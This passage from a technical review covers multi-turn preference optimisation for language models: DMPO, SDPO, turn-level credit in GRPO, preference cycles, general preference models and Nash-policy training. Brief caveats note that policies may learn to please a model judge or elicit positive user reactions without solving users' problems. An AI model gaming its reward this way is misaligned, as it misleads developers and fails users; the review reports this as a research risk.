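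Gao and colleagues left out PPO, which needs a critic, because of its memory demands, so their experiments can't show whether avoiding a critic reduces quality.

### Extending DPO to several turns

Often a developer can't continue a conversation from an arbitrary point and has only pairs of finished conversations, one better and one worse, that share an opening. Adding up the DPO terms for all the turns leaves normalising sums that don't cancel once the two conversations have diverged.

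Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, got round this by changing the penalty. Their method, DMPO, uses the *occupancy measure* d^π(s, y), which is how often a policy π encounters history s and gives reply y, with a discount factor γ that makes later turns count less. If the penalty is the KL divergence between the occupancy measures of π and μ, the optimum is

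d⋆(s, y) = d^μ(s, y) exp(r(s, y)/τ) / Z

where r(s, y) is now the reward for one turn. This Z sums over all histories and replies together, so it is a single constant.

One obstacle remains. DMPO scores a conversation by the discounted sum of its turn rewards, so log Z enters 1 + γ + … + γ^{H−1} times, which differs between conversations of different lengths. Shi and colleagues divide each conversation's sum by this factor, and log Z cancels. The unknown probabilities of the user's messages cancel as well, because they are the same for both policies. The result is the DPO loss with a weight for each turn:

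−log σ( τ Σ_h w_h log[π(y_h⁺ | s_h⁺)/μ(y_h⁺ | s_h⁺)] − τ Σ_h w_h log[π(y_h⁻ | s_h⁻)/μ(y_h⁻ | s_h⁻)] )

w_h = (γ^{h−1} − γ^H)/(1 − γ^H)

where H is the length of the conversation in question. For five turns and γ = 0.9, the weights are 1, 0.76, 0.54, 0.34 and 0.16. Early replies weigh more because they affect the probability of every later history. As γ approaches 0, only the first reply counts and DMPO becomes ordinary DPO. Even as γ approaches 1, the last of five replies gets only a fifth of the first one's weight. DMPO thus assigns credit by position alone, and a disastrous final reply always counts least.

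Shi and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no policy that achieves d⋆. For example, d⋆ might require fewer histories in which the user gives up, but the policy controls only its own replies. They call the loss a good approximation. In *SDPO*, Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025) also object that the discount appears twice, in the occupancy measure and in the sum of rewards, and that the division by length has no rigorous justification.

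The experiments tested agents on shopping on a simulated website, doing elementary science experiments in a text game and carrying out household tasks, but not on conversation. With Llama-2-7B and carefully filtered data, DMPO scored 0.701 on shopping, against 0.698 for ETO, an earlier method that adds up the DPO terms without weights. On science tasks, DMPO scored 0.724 to ETO's 0.685 when the tasks were familiar, and 0.617 to 0.611 when they were unfamiliar. When the losing examples contained a lot of meaningless repetition, a small γ worked best, presumably because it gave most of the later turns almost no weight. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) applies DMPO to agents that work at a computer's command line.

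Ma and colleagues compared these losses on SOTOPIA, a dialogue benchmark in which two models play characters with private goals, for instance in a negotiation. GPT-4o rates how far each character achieved its goal, from 0 to 10. When Llama-3.1-8B played both sides, DPO on a single turn scored 7.95, ETO 8.29 and DMPO 8.28. Training on several turns helped, but DMPO's weights did not raise the score further.

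The paper's own method, SDPO, scored 8.56 by narrowing down where the conversation went wrong. GPT-4o finds the faulty turn in a poor conversation, and the model generates five new continuations from just before it. If the best continuation beats the original, GPT-4o picks out the stretch that made it better, usually three turns. SDPO then compares this stretch with one of equal length from the poor conversation, so that the log Z terms cancel without any division. Training collapsed when the lengths differed, with three rejected turns against one preferred turn, or five against three.

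Ma and colleagues' derivation, which they call rigorous, seems to have a gap. Substituting the occupancy measure into their sum of rewards should again give earlier turns in the stretch more weight, but their loss weights all turns equally. The experimental result doesn't depend on the derivation. In a comparison that varied only the stretch, a stretch of three turns scored 8.40 and a stretch of all the turns after the error scored 8.19, which suggests that leaving out irrelevant turns reduces noise.

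### Critics and look-ahead

*SWEET-RL* (2025) keeps the critic but makes its task easier. The critic scores individual turns, using information during training that the model doesn't have. In a programming task, for instance, access to the finished program could help the critic score an early question by whether it helped produce that program. The model never receives this information, so it can't learn to rely on it. On ColBench, a benchmark of collaborative programming and web design, the method raised success and win rates by 6 percentage points over the best competing algorithms. It suits tasks with a known solution better than open-ended conversation, where the critic may have no such information.

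Another option is to estimate a reply's consequences by simulating them. *Preference Tree Optimization* (Baruch, Butman and colleagues, 2026) does this for motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change. At each counsellor turn, the model writes several candidate replies. For each one, the simulation adds five messages, three from a virtual patient and two from the counsellor, and a model judge scores the resulting conversation. The best and worst candidates form a DPO pair if their scores differ by at least 0.1. The conversation continues from the best candidate, so a single dialogue yields many pairs.

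Each pair contains two replies to the same history, so ordinary DPO applies. REFUEL also compares replies by their consequences, but it simulates the conversation to its end and uses the size of the difference between the replies' scores. The tree method picks the replies with the highest and lowest of several noisy scores, which favours replies whose simulations happened to go unusually well or badly.

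Baruch and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B for seven rounds with look-ahead and seven without, and tested the model from each round on 96 patient profiles. The average questionnaire score rose from 3.45 to 3.78 for the best model without look-ahead and to 3.98 for the best model with it. The difference was not statistically significant overall (p = 0.08), but it was significant on the questions about the counsellor's relationship with the patient. Six of the seven models trained with look-ahead did better than every model trained without it, so look-ahead may well help.

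A bigger concern is that GPT-3.5 played the patients, chose the training pairs and graded the final test. A model could do well just by learning to produce responses that GPT-3.5 rates highly. Baruch and colleagues report that human assessments agreed only moderately with GPT-3.5's judgements.

Long, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization*, grade every reply in the tree instead of the whole branch. A model judge gives each of the coach's messages three scores from 1 to 5, for encouraging talk of change, for handling resistance and for empathy. The method then works back from the ends of the branches:

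Q(n) = r(n) + γ × (average Q of the messages that follow n)

Client messages have r = 0. Suppose γ = 0.9 and every branch ends with the coach's next message. An open question that scores 3 and leads to replies averaging 5 has an expected return of 3 + 0.9² × 5 = 7.05. Advice that scores 4 but leads to replies averaging 2 has an expected return of 4 + 0.9² × 2 = 5.62, so the question is the better choice despite its lower immediate score.

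Long and colleagues pair two replies only if one is at least as good as the other on all three dimensions and better on at least one. They also train the simulated client on the reversed preferences, so that it becomes steadily harder to coach. In their tests, training both the coach and the client worked substantially better than training the coach alone.

### Reward models for conversations

REFUEL depends on a reward model that can score a complete conversation well. Its theorem concerns only the score that model gives, so it would hold even if the model scored conversations badly. *MUSIC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual preference datasets are poorly suited to training such a model. Most pairs have a single turn or differ only in the last turn, so a reward model has few chances to learn about consistency or about mistakes spread over several turns.

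Human comparisons of long conversations are expensive, so Li and colleagues generated pairs automatically. They cut an existing dialogue at a random turn and had Gemini 1.5 Pro continue it twice, writing both the user's and the assistant's messages. In one continuation, the assistant answers the user normally. In the other, which becomes the rejected example, a hidden prompt changes each user message before the assistant reads it. The saved transcript contains the original messages, so each reply seems to slightly miss what the user said.

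The experiment compared two reward models trained from Gemma-2-9B, one on about 73,000 existing preference pairs and the other on the same data plus 31,000 generated pairs. In the test, an assistant wrote two, four or eight candidate replies at each of three turns, and one of the reward models chose among them. Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the conversations guided by the model trained with the generated pairs, and the margin generally grew with the number of candidates. The generated pairs did not reduce accuracy on RewardBench, a mostly single-turn test.

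This is good evidence that the extra pairs changed the reward model in the intended direction, as judged by Gemini 1.5 Pro. But Gemini also wrote those pairs, and no person confirmed that the rejected conversations were worse. The test also chose each reply by its immediate score. Nobody trained a policy on the new reward model, so it is unknown whether the reward model would improve a method like REFUEL.

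### Credit by turn in group-relative training

Many recent projects use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which replaces the critic with a comparison among several attempts. The model has K conversations from the same starting point, and each gets the credit

A = (R − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

where R is the final reward. If two of eight conversations succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, each success gets +1.73 and each failure −0.58. In its basic form, GRPO gives this credit to every token the model wrote in that conversation, good or bad. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

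*UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested finer divisions of credit in eight simulated environments, including travel planning, persuasion and guessing games. Most of the environments give a small reward whenever a turn makes measurable progress. Training collapsed when these rewards were used directly as each turn's credit. A useful question often earns no reward at the time, even though it narrows down the answer for later turns.

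They then separately varied how they scored the whole conversation and how they assigned credit to each turn. The score was either the plain sum of the turn rewards or a discounted sum that favours early progress. With equal credit for every turn, switching from the plain sum to the discounted sum raised Qwen3-8B's average result from 0.508 to 0.565. Changing how credit was assigned made less difference, with results between 0.534 and 0.565, and equal credit did best. The pattern was the same for the smaller Qwen3-4B.

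Qian and colleagues conclude that scoring the whole conversation well matters more than distinguishing between turns. That holds for the schemes they tried, but one of these was biased against late turns. It credited each turn with the rewards still to come, which is a one-sample estimate of the turn's Q-value and should be a sensible choice. But the formula then subtracts the average score of whole conversations. Little reward remains by a late turn, so that turn comes out below average even if the reply was excellent. Comparing each turn with the same turn in other conversations would be a fairer test.

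Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, do make that comparison, and take their evidence from the user's next message. Their method, feedback-aware credit assignment, looks at everything the agent did between two user messages and gives it +1, 0 or −1:

- +1 if the user confirms, ends the conversation satisfied or supplies information the agent asked for;
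- 0 if the response is vague or invalid;
- −1 if the user asks for clarification, challenges the solution or changes the goal.

The method standardises these values across the group at each turn number and adds half the result to the ordinary GRPO credit. A clarifying question can therefore earn credit as soon as the user answers it. The reactions can also provide a signal when all the attempts in a group succeed or all fail, which happened in 39% of groups with the 8B model and 31% with the 14B model.

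Zhao and colleagues tested customer-service agents in nine domains and trained three models of each size with each method. The average success rate rose from 34.7% to 40.6% for Qwen3-8B and from 42.5% to 52.7% for Qwen3-14B, and all three runs improved at both sizes. In a single run with the 8B model, the gain disappeared when they shifted the user reactions by one turn or randomised them. The benefit therefore comes from using each reaction to assess the turn before it, not just from varying the credit between turns.

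The average gains come mostly from two of the nine domains, both telecom support, where the 14B model's success rates rose from 26.3% to 83.6% and from 50.6% to 82.7%. Its average gain in the other seven domains was only about 0.4 points. Telecom users carry out steps on their own phones and report what happened, so their next message directly shows whether the agent's instruction worked. An airline customer usually can't tell whether the agent has changed the right database entry, so their reaction is a much poorer guide to whether the agent succeeded.

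The method is also easier to apply to the simulated user than to real people, because the simulated user privately reports its type of reaction with each message. With real people, a developer would have to infer the reaction from the text. Another problem is that an agent that earns credit for positive reactions may learn to elicit them without solving the user's problem. The share of positive reactions rose from 70% to 83% during training. Zhao and colleagues kept the reaction's weight at one half so that completing the task would remain the main source of credit, which they say reduces this risk but does not remove it.

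## Preferences that no scalar reward can represent

The methods in the previous section all give a number to each conversation or turn. Some patterns of preference do not fit any assignment of numbers, however much data a developer collects.

### General preferences

A *general preference* gives a probability for every pair of replies. The preference model of Munos and colleagues estimates this probability, P(y ≻ y′ | x), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′ as a reply to prompt x. The only constraint is that P(y ≻ y′ | x) and P(y′ ≻ y | x) add up to 1, so a reply wins against itself half the time. The preference for one policy over another is the average of this probability over the replies that each would give. The definition applies equally when y and y′ are whole conversations.

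Ten replies form 45 pairs, and under a general preference all 45 probabilities can vary independently. The Bradley–Terry model computes them from ten scores, only nine of which are free because the zero point is arbitrary. It can fail to represent a general preference in three ways.

### Cycles

Suppose three raters rank three replies, A, B and C. One prefers A to B to C, another B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. Each rater is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This circular group preference is called a Condorcet cycle.

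To predict a two-thirds majority, the Bradley–Terry model needs a score gap of log 2, or 0.69. Going once round the circle, the gaps would have to add up to 3 × 0.69, or 2.08. But

(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0

whatever the scores are. Munos and colleagues prove that the best Bradley–Terry fit reproduces each reply's average win rate against the replies in the data. If all three replies are equally common, each wins half its comparisons, so the best fit gives them all the same score.

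The model then predicts 50% for every pair, for an average log loss of log 2, or 0.693. A model that predicted the true two-thirds would have a loss of 0.637, which is the lowest possible because the raters disagree. The reward model could not close this gap with more data or a larger network.

### A clear order with the wrong probabilities

Preferences can also follow a consistent order and still not fit a scalar reward. Suppose A answers a question with a list, B answers it in prose, and C is B with a spelling mistake. A slight majority prefers lists, and people care more about the format than the mistake, so A beats each of the other two 55% of the time. B beats C 95% of the time.

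Scores can express the majority order, A, B, C, but not the probabilities. B has to be 2.94 points above C to win 95% of the time, but A has to be 0.20 above each of them to win 55% of the time. If every pair is equally common, the best fit puts B on top, because B wins 70% of its comparisons and A only 55%. The fitted model gives B a 61% chance of beating A, although most people prefer A.

Replacing the logistic function with another curve would not solve this. Suppose every reply has a fixed score and choices vary only because of independent noise of the same kind. Then if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, A must beat C at least as often as A beats B, and at least as often as B beats C. This is called *strong stochastic transitivity*. Here A would have to beat C at least 95% of the time. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are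 Transitive, not Additive*, prove that Elo scores, which have the same form, fail on some simple games with a consistent order.

### Scores that depend on the comparisons

Munos and colleagues prove that when the Bradley–Terry model does not fit the preferences exactly, the best-fitting scores can change even if nobody's preferences do.

If B makes up half of the replies in the data for the three-rater cycle, and A and C a quarter each, the best scores are about 0.17 for A, 0 for B and −0.17 for C. A scores highest because it usually beats B, the reply it is compared with most often. The model also ranks A above C, though two of the three raters prefer C. If C makes up half of the data instead, B scores highest.

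Adding near-copies of a reply has the same effect as repeating it. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out that Elo ratings can be manipulated by adding agents that perform much like an existing one.

This matters for RLHF because the policy that writes the replies changes during training, so scores fitted to an early policy's replies may not be the best fit for a later policy's. A preference model sees both replies, so with unlimited data it learns the right probability for each pair, however often that pair occurs. With limited data it will still be more accurate on common kinds of reply, and Munos and colleagues claim only that it should be much less sensitive to changes in the policy than fitted scores are.

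### The argument for dropping scores

Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object to reward models on roughly these grounds:

1. A reward model places all outputs in a single order, so it cannot represent cycles.
2. People's preferences contain cycles, either because individuals are inconsistent or because the preferences of many raters are combined.
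3. A preference model can represent cycles, so training should use one.

The claim about a single order is a matter of logic. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) also prove the converse, that if there are no ties and no cycles, some score ranks every pair as the majority does. They also prove that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so checking triples is enough to detect any cycle.

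The conclusion holds only if cycles are common enough, and the majorities in them large enough, to affect training. A cycle of two-thirds majorities adds 0.057 to the Bradley–Terry model's log loss. A cycle of 51% majorities adds only 0.0002, which a developer could safely ignore.

A scalar reward can sometimes identify the best reply even when preferences contain a cycle. Liu and colleagues give an example with four replies, in which three form a cycle and the fourth narrowly beats each of them. No scalar reward can represent all of these preferences, but a Bradley–Terry model fitted to an equal number of comparisons for each pair would still rank the fourth reply first.

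Even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right, the policy with the highest average score may not have the highest win rate if something restricts the policy, as a KL penalty does. Munos and colleagues describe three replies with scores of 0, log 9 and log 2, and a policy that has to give the first reply twice as often as the second. Mixing the first two replies in that ratio earns an average score of 0.73, while always giving the third earns 0.69. But the third reply beats the mixture, though only 50.5% of the time.

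### Are individuals inconsistent?

Swamy and colleagues cite two works to support their claim that psychology contradicts the assumption that each person's preferences are consistent. One of them, a 1970 work by Martin Gardner, is about dice that beat one another in a circle, so it is not evidence about people.

In Amos Tversky's 1969 study of choices between gambles, some participants repeatedly accepted a slightly lower chance of winning for a slightly higher prize, but preferred the better chance when these small differences had added up to a large one. Later statistical re-analyses disputed how many of them were truly inconsistent, since people who waver between options will produce some cycles by chance.

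A person could also produce a cycle by choosing whichever option is better on most of several criteria. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) looked for such cycles in language models' results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. It treated measures such as accuracy, running time and output length as voters. In 51 subjects, at least one set of three measures produced a cycle among three models. The search covered so many combinations that it could easily turn up at least one cycle per subject, and people don't have to choose by counting criteria.

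The case that individual raters are inconsistent is therefore weak, at least for judgements of text. But the argument for general preferences does not depend on it, because the three-rater cycle arises even though each rater is consistent.

### Are groups?

Liu and colleagues ask how often consistent raters produce a cycle. Three replies have six possible rankings, and about 6% of all the ways to divide raters among these rankings are cyclic. As the number of replies, n, grows, a cycle somewhere becomes almost certain. If at least three raters choose their rankings at random,

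P(at least one cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁ exp(−c₂ n)

for some positive constants c₁ and c₂. This is less dramatic than it sounds. A hundred replies contain 161,700 triples, so a cycle is very likely to turn up even if any one triple rarely forms one.

Liu and colleagues extend the result to raters who tend to prefer some replies to others. In their version of the Luce model, each reply i has a positive weight λᵢ. A rater picks a favourite with probability proportional to the weights, then a second choice from the remaining replies, and so on. The chance that a random rater prefers i to j is then λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with log λᵢ as the score. Cycles between replies of different weights therefore come from having too few raters and would disappear in a large enough panel. A scalar reward would describe the population perfectly.

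So the theorem is good evidence that small panels produce cycles, but not that whole populations do. But real populations need not follow the Luce model, and some human data point to lasting disagreement. In the Moral Machine experiment, people decided whom a runaway car should hit. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) fitted a mixture of rankings to these choices and found that the mixture used the equivalent of 2.6 rankings.

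*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) reports a cycle in the votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the replies of two language models. The cycle is among three small, older models (RWKV-4-Raven-14B, ChatGLM-6B and GPT4All-13B-snoozy), and it could be partly due to chance if the three were close. One model in the dataset beat every other, so the votes still identified a winner. The votes also cover many different prompts, so they cannot show whether people's preferences among replies to a single prompt are cyclic.

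### Are model judges?

A model judge can compare every pair in a triple, which makes cycles easier to count. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compare the replies that three models gave to the instructions in AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness. They did this for four triples and averaged each judgement over both orders of the two replies.

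GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were inconsistent on 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions, most often when the three models were similar in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo's were inconsistent on 21% to 23%. Tossing a coin for each pair would give a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was hardly more consistent than chance.

Part of the inconsistency came from the judges' tendency to favour a reply because of its position. But GPT-4-Turbo also produced cycles on instructions where swapping the replies never changed its choice. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the position effect but made cycles more common. Xu and colleagues found no cycles among 20 models when they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's judgements over all instructions.

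Both judges are old, and newer ones may be more consistent. But model judges, which often stand in for people during training, can produce cyclic preferences. A policy trained on such a judge may be learning the judge's mistakes, so developers have less reason to preserve the cycles.

### Noise or missing context

One reply to this evidence is that cycles are errors and a model should smooth them out. *ELSPR* (2025) treats cycles in model judges' preferences as errors and cleans the data used to train the judges.

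Chawla and colleagues tested whether noise is a sufficient explanation. They had seven open-weight models choose repeatedly between items in four tasks: picking the funnier joke, the person a car should hit, the larger US city and the isotope with the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and the models saw every pair in both orders and with four wordings of the question.

In nearly every combination of model and task, the model's choices violated strong stochastic transitivity by more than a single score plus independent noise could explain. The violations remained significant with wording and order held fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better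 than a single ranking.

This rules out the simplest kind of noise, but not all error. The mixture for OLMo 3 7B used the equivalent of almost five rankings of cities by population. Only one such ranking is correct, so some of the extra rankings must reflect confusion rather than a variety of values.

The other reply is that the reward is missing an input. In the three-rater example, a reward r(x, y, z) that also depends on the rater, z, reproduces every judgement, and the cycle appears only after averaging over z. The same applies if z stands for the purpose of the request or the criterion that matters most to the user.

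This argument is strong when the developer can observe z, because a personalised reward would then serve each user better than any average. When z is unknown, a single policy has to serve everyone, and the averaged preferences are again cyclic. No single score can describe them, though several hidden scores can, as in the mixture that Chawla and colleagues fitted. The developer then has to decide what training should aim for when preferences form a cycle. One proposal is to have the policy choose among replies at random, with probabilities set so that no alternative beats the mixture more than half the time.

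### Building a preference model

The most direct preference model is a language model that reads the prompt and both replies. Munos and colleagues suggest starting from a model that has simply been asked which reply it prefers, then fine-tuning it on human comparisons. The loss is

−log P(y⁺ ≻ y⁻ | x)

which is the reward-model loss without the assumption that the probability comes from two scores. The network may give inconsistent answers when the replies change places, and averaging over both orders corrects this. The main drawback is cost. Eight replies form 28 pairs, or 56 readings in both orders, whereas a reward model reads each reply once.

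*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) introduced the General Preference Model (GPM), which also reads each reply only once. It turns each reply into a vector v and computes

s(y, y′) = vᵀ R v′,  P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(s(y, y′))

R is a *skew-symmetric* matrix, so swapping the replies reverses the sign of s. The two probabilities therefore always add up to 1. In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the vectors have length 1, R is fixed, and the network sets the strength of each component according to the prompt.

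With two dimensions, every reply is a point on a circle, and the formula reduces to

s(y, y′) = λ(x) sin(θ − θ′)

where θ and θ′ are the replies' angles and λ(x) is the strength for that prompt. Place A, B and C 120 degrees apart, and each beats the next by the same amount. A strength of 0.8 gives s = 0.69 and thus the two-thirds majorities that no scalar reward could produce.

The circle has the opposite weakness. A reply beats only those less than 180 degrees behind it, so no fourth reply can beat all of A, B and C. More dimensions help, and *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* proves that vectors with 2k dimensions can represent any pattern of preferences among k replies. But a language model can write an enormous number of replies, and the number of dimensions is fixed in advance. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any fixed number of dimensions,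 there is some cycle for which the vectors cannot represent a reply that beats every member.

Statisticians use similar matrices. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (Lee and Chen, 2025) reports better results with them than with Bradley–Terry, both in simulations and on real data. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same structure to prove how quickly a policy can improve as it collects comparisons.

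### Separating the ranking from the cycles

Huang and colleagues solve the problem of the dominant reply by adding an ordinary score:

s(y, y′) = [r(y) − r(y′)] + vᵀ W v′

where W is again skew-symmetric. They call this the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic (HRC) model. A reply with a high enough r beats all the others, whatever cycles they form among themselves.

The split follows from a theorem in game theory and treats each preference as log-odds, log[P/(1 − P)]. A reply's score is its average log-odds against all replies, including 0 against itself. The cyclic part is what remains after subtracting the score differences. For example, if A beats B by 1.0, B beats C by 1.0, and C beats A by 0.4, the scores are 0.2 for A, 0 for B and −0.2 for C, and the cyclic part has each reply beating the next by 0.8.

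These scores are averages over a set of replies, so they too depend on which replies are in the set. The trained model also does not fully separate the two parts. The cyclic part contains no ranking only if the vectors average to zero, but in one trained model they averaged about (0.13, −0.51). Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the cyclic part may have learned some of the ranking.

### Accuracy against Bradley–Terry

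Huang and colleagues trained all three kinds of model on the same preference dataset and tested them on RewardBench 2, where most tasks require picking the best of four replies.

| Average accuracy (%) | Bradley–Terry | GPM, 2 dimensions | GPM, 4 dimensions | HRC, score + 2 dimensions | HRC, score + 4 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 55.9 | 55.3 | 56.4 | 57.6 | 57.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1 | 70.1 | 69.7 | 71.0 | 70.7 |

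GPM does about as well as Bradley–Terry, and HRC is only 0.6 to 1.7 points better. Removing the requirement that vectors have length 1 raised the larger HRC model's accuracy on Llama from 70.7% to 71.3%, so minor design choices matter about as much as the choice between a reward model and a preference model.

RewardBench 2 is also a poor test of the main claim, because its tasks have right and wrong answers, so cycles are unlikely to appear. Huang and colleagues tested the claim directly by constructing cycles from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates each reply on several qualities. In each set of four replies, three formed a cycle and the fourth beat them all. The models first learned to recognise the dominant reply, reaching about 75% accuracy. HRC and the four-dimensional GPM then learned the cycle, but the two-dimensional GPM never did. HRC learned to recognise the dominant reply faster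 than the four-dimensional GPM and finished with higher accuracy. These results show that preference models can learn cycles when the data contain them, but because the researchers constructed the cycles, they don't show that cycles occur in ordinary preference data.

Some training methods that aim at general preferences do not use a pairwise model. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) re-implements the practical version of one of these, Direct Nash Optimization. A language model such as GPT-4o rates each reply separately against a list of criteria, and the reply with the higher rating counts as preferred. Because the ratings are scalars, the resulting preferences cannot form a cycle.

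## The Nash policy as a goal for training

Even when preferences form a cycle, training can aim for a *Nash policy*, one that no other policy beats more than half the time.

### The max-min objective

Let P(π ≻ π′) be policy π's win rate against policy π′, averaged over prompts. Munos and colleagues define the goal as

π⋆ = arg max_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′)

The inner minimum is a candidate policy's win rate against the opponent that does best against it. The Nash policy is the candidate with the highest worst-case win rate.

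The formula describes a game in which two players each choose a policy, and each player's score is their policy's win rate against the other's. The game is symmetric because both players choose from the same set of policies and are scored by the same rule. The two win rates always add up to 1.

The value of the game is therefore one half. No policy can guarantee more, because the opponent can copy it, and every policy wins exactly half the time against itself. A player who saw the opponent's policy first could also copy it, which guarantees at least half. Von Neumann proved in his minimax theorem of 1928 that revealing one's policy first is no disadvantage in games of this kind, where players may choose at random. Some policy therefore wins at least half the time against every opponent.

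In the three-rater cycle of the previous section, each single reply loses to one of the others two-thirds of the time. A policy that gives A, B and C equally often wins against A at a rate of

1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/3 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 1/2

and does the same against B and C. An opponent that mixes replies gets an average of these results, so it cannot do better.

A user normally sees one reply, so the model has no opponent when it is in use. In the game, the opponent stands for all the other policies a developer could have trained, and the Nash policy is guaranteed not to lose a head-to-head test against any of them.

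### From voting theory to language models

The idea comes from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. According to the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), Kreweras introduced it and Fishburn later developed it systematically. They wanted a fair way to choose among candidates when majorities form a cycle, and proposed a *maximal lottery*, a set of probabilities for the candidates that no other set beats on average. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), which dates the two works to 1965 and 1984, argues that this rule is particularly well suited to language models. When there are few candidates, linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds the lottery quickly. A language model has far too many possible replies to list, so finding the lottery requires the self-play algorithms of the next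 section.

Dudík and colleagues reached the same solution in 2015 while studying *dueling bandits*, problems in which a learner repeatedly picks two options and finds out only which one won. They named it the von Neumann winner. Swamy and colleagues call it the minimax winner.

### Three types of annotator

Munos and colleagues illustrate the goal with an example of three replies and three types of annotator. Type 1 always prefers reply 2 to reply 1, type 2 prefers reply 1 to reply 3, and type 3 prefers reply 3 to reply 2. In all other comparisons the annotators are indifferent and pick at random. Type 1 makes up 1/3 − ε of the population, and types 2 and 3 each make up 1/3 + ε/2.

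With ε = 0.06, the shares are 27.3%, 36.3% and 36.3%. Reply 2 beats reply 1 whenever the annotator is of type 1 and half the time otherwise, which gives 0.273 + 0.727/2, or 0.637. The other entries follow in the same way:

| Probability of winning | Against reply 1 | Against reply 2 | Against reply 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply 1 | 0.500 | 0.363 | 0.682 |
| Reply 2 | 0.637 | 0.500 | 0.318 |
| Reply 3 | 0.318 | 0.682 | 0.500 |

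Reply 2 beats reply 1, reply 1 beats reply 3, and reply 3 beats reply 2. In a cycle of three, the Nash policy gives each reply a probability proportional to the winning margin *between the other two*. The margin is 0.273 between replies 1 and 2 and 0.363 for each of the other pairs, so the probabilities are about 0.363, 0.363 and 0.273 for replies 1, 2 and 3. Against reply 1, this policy wins

0.363 × 0.5 + 0.363 × 0.637 + 0.273 × 0.318 = 0.5

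of the time, and the results against replies 2 and 3 are the same.

A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair gives the replies scores of about 0.06, −0.06 and 0. Maximising that reward means always giving reply 1, although reply 2 beats it 64% of the time. If ε changes to −0.06, the scores of replies 1 and 2 swap, and the reward-maximising policy switches to always giving reply 2. The Nash policy's probabilities only shift to 0.303, 0.303 and 0.393.

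Munos and colleagues conclude that the Nash policy is better aligned with diverse preferences and less sensitive to small changes in the population. The difference in sensitivity is partly due to leaving out the KL penalty. With a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1, ordinary RLHF would give the three replies with probabilities of 54%, 16% and 30%, which also change smoothly with ε.

The first point is weaker than it looks, because the Nash policy's mix of replies is set so that nothing can beat it, and that mix need not match how many people want each reply. Each type of annotator cares about only one comparison, in which type 1 favours reply 2, type 2 favours reply 1 and type 3 favours reply 3. Type 3 makes up 36.3% of annotators and type 1 makes up 27.3%, yet type 3's favourite appears 27.3% of the time and type 1's favourite 36.3%.

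### What the KL penalty changes

In practice, developers also want the policy to stay near the reference policy. Munos and colleagues therefore charge both players for leaving it:

P_τ(π ≻ π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − τ KL(π ‖ μ) + τ KL(π′ ‖ μ)

They prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium. Without the penalty there can be several. For instance, if two replies tie with each other and beat everything else, any mixture of the two is a Nash policy. With the penalty, each opponent has only one best response. In a two-player game of this kind, any two equilibrium policies must be best responses to each other as well as to themselves, so they are the same policy.

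The equilibrium satisfies

π(y) = μ(y) exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ) / Z

which is the RLHF solution with the score replaced by the reply's win rate against the policy itself. Since π appears on both sides, an algorithm has to approach the solution step by step.

But the unique equilibrium differs from the original game's. Suppose there are two replies, A and B, that A beats B 60% of the time, and that μ gives A 10% of the time. The original Nash policy always gives A. With τ = 0.1, the penalised equilibrium multiplies the odds of A by exp(0.1/0.1), or 2.72, which raises its probability from 10% to 23%. A policy that always gave A would beat this equilibrium 58% of the time. Lowering τ to 0.02 raises A's probability to 94%.

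A weaker guarantee survives. Since the equilibrium scores at least one half in the penalised game,

P(π⋆ ≻ π′) ≥ 1/2 − τ [KL(π′ ‖ μ) − KL(π⋆ ‖ μ)]

for every opponent π′. Any policy that stays at least as close to the reference policy as π⋆ does can therefore beat it at most half the time. How much that is worth depends on how good the reference policy was.

### Which replies can appear

If one reply beats every other, the unpenalised Nash policy always gives it. More generally, social choice theory defines the *Smith set* as the smallest group of replies that all beat every reply outside the group. Liu and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, proved that if there are no ties, the Nash policy gives only replies from this set. If the set has more than one member, the policy mixes several of them.

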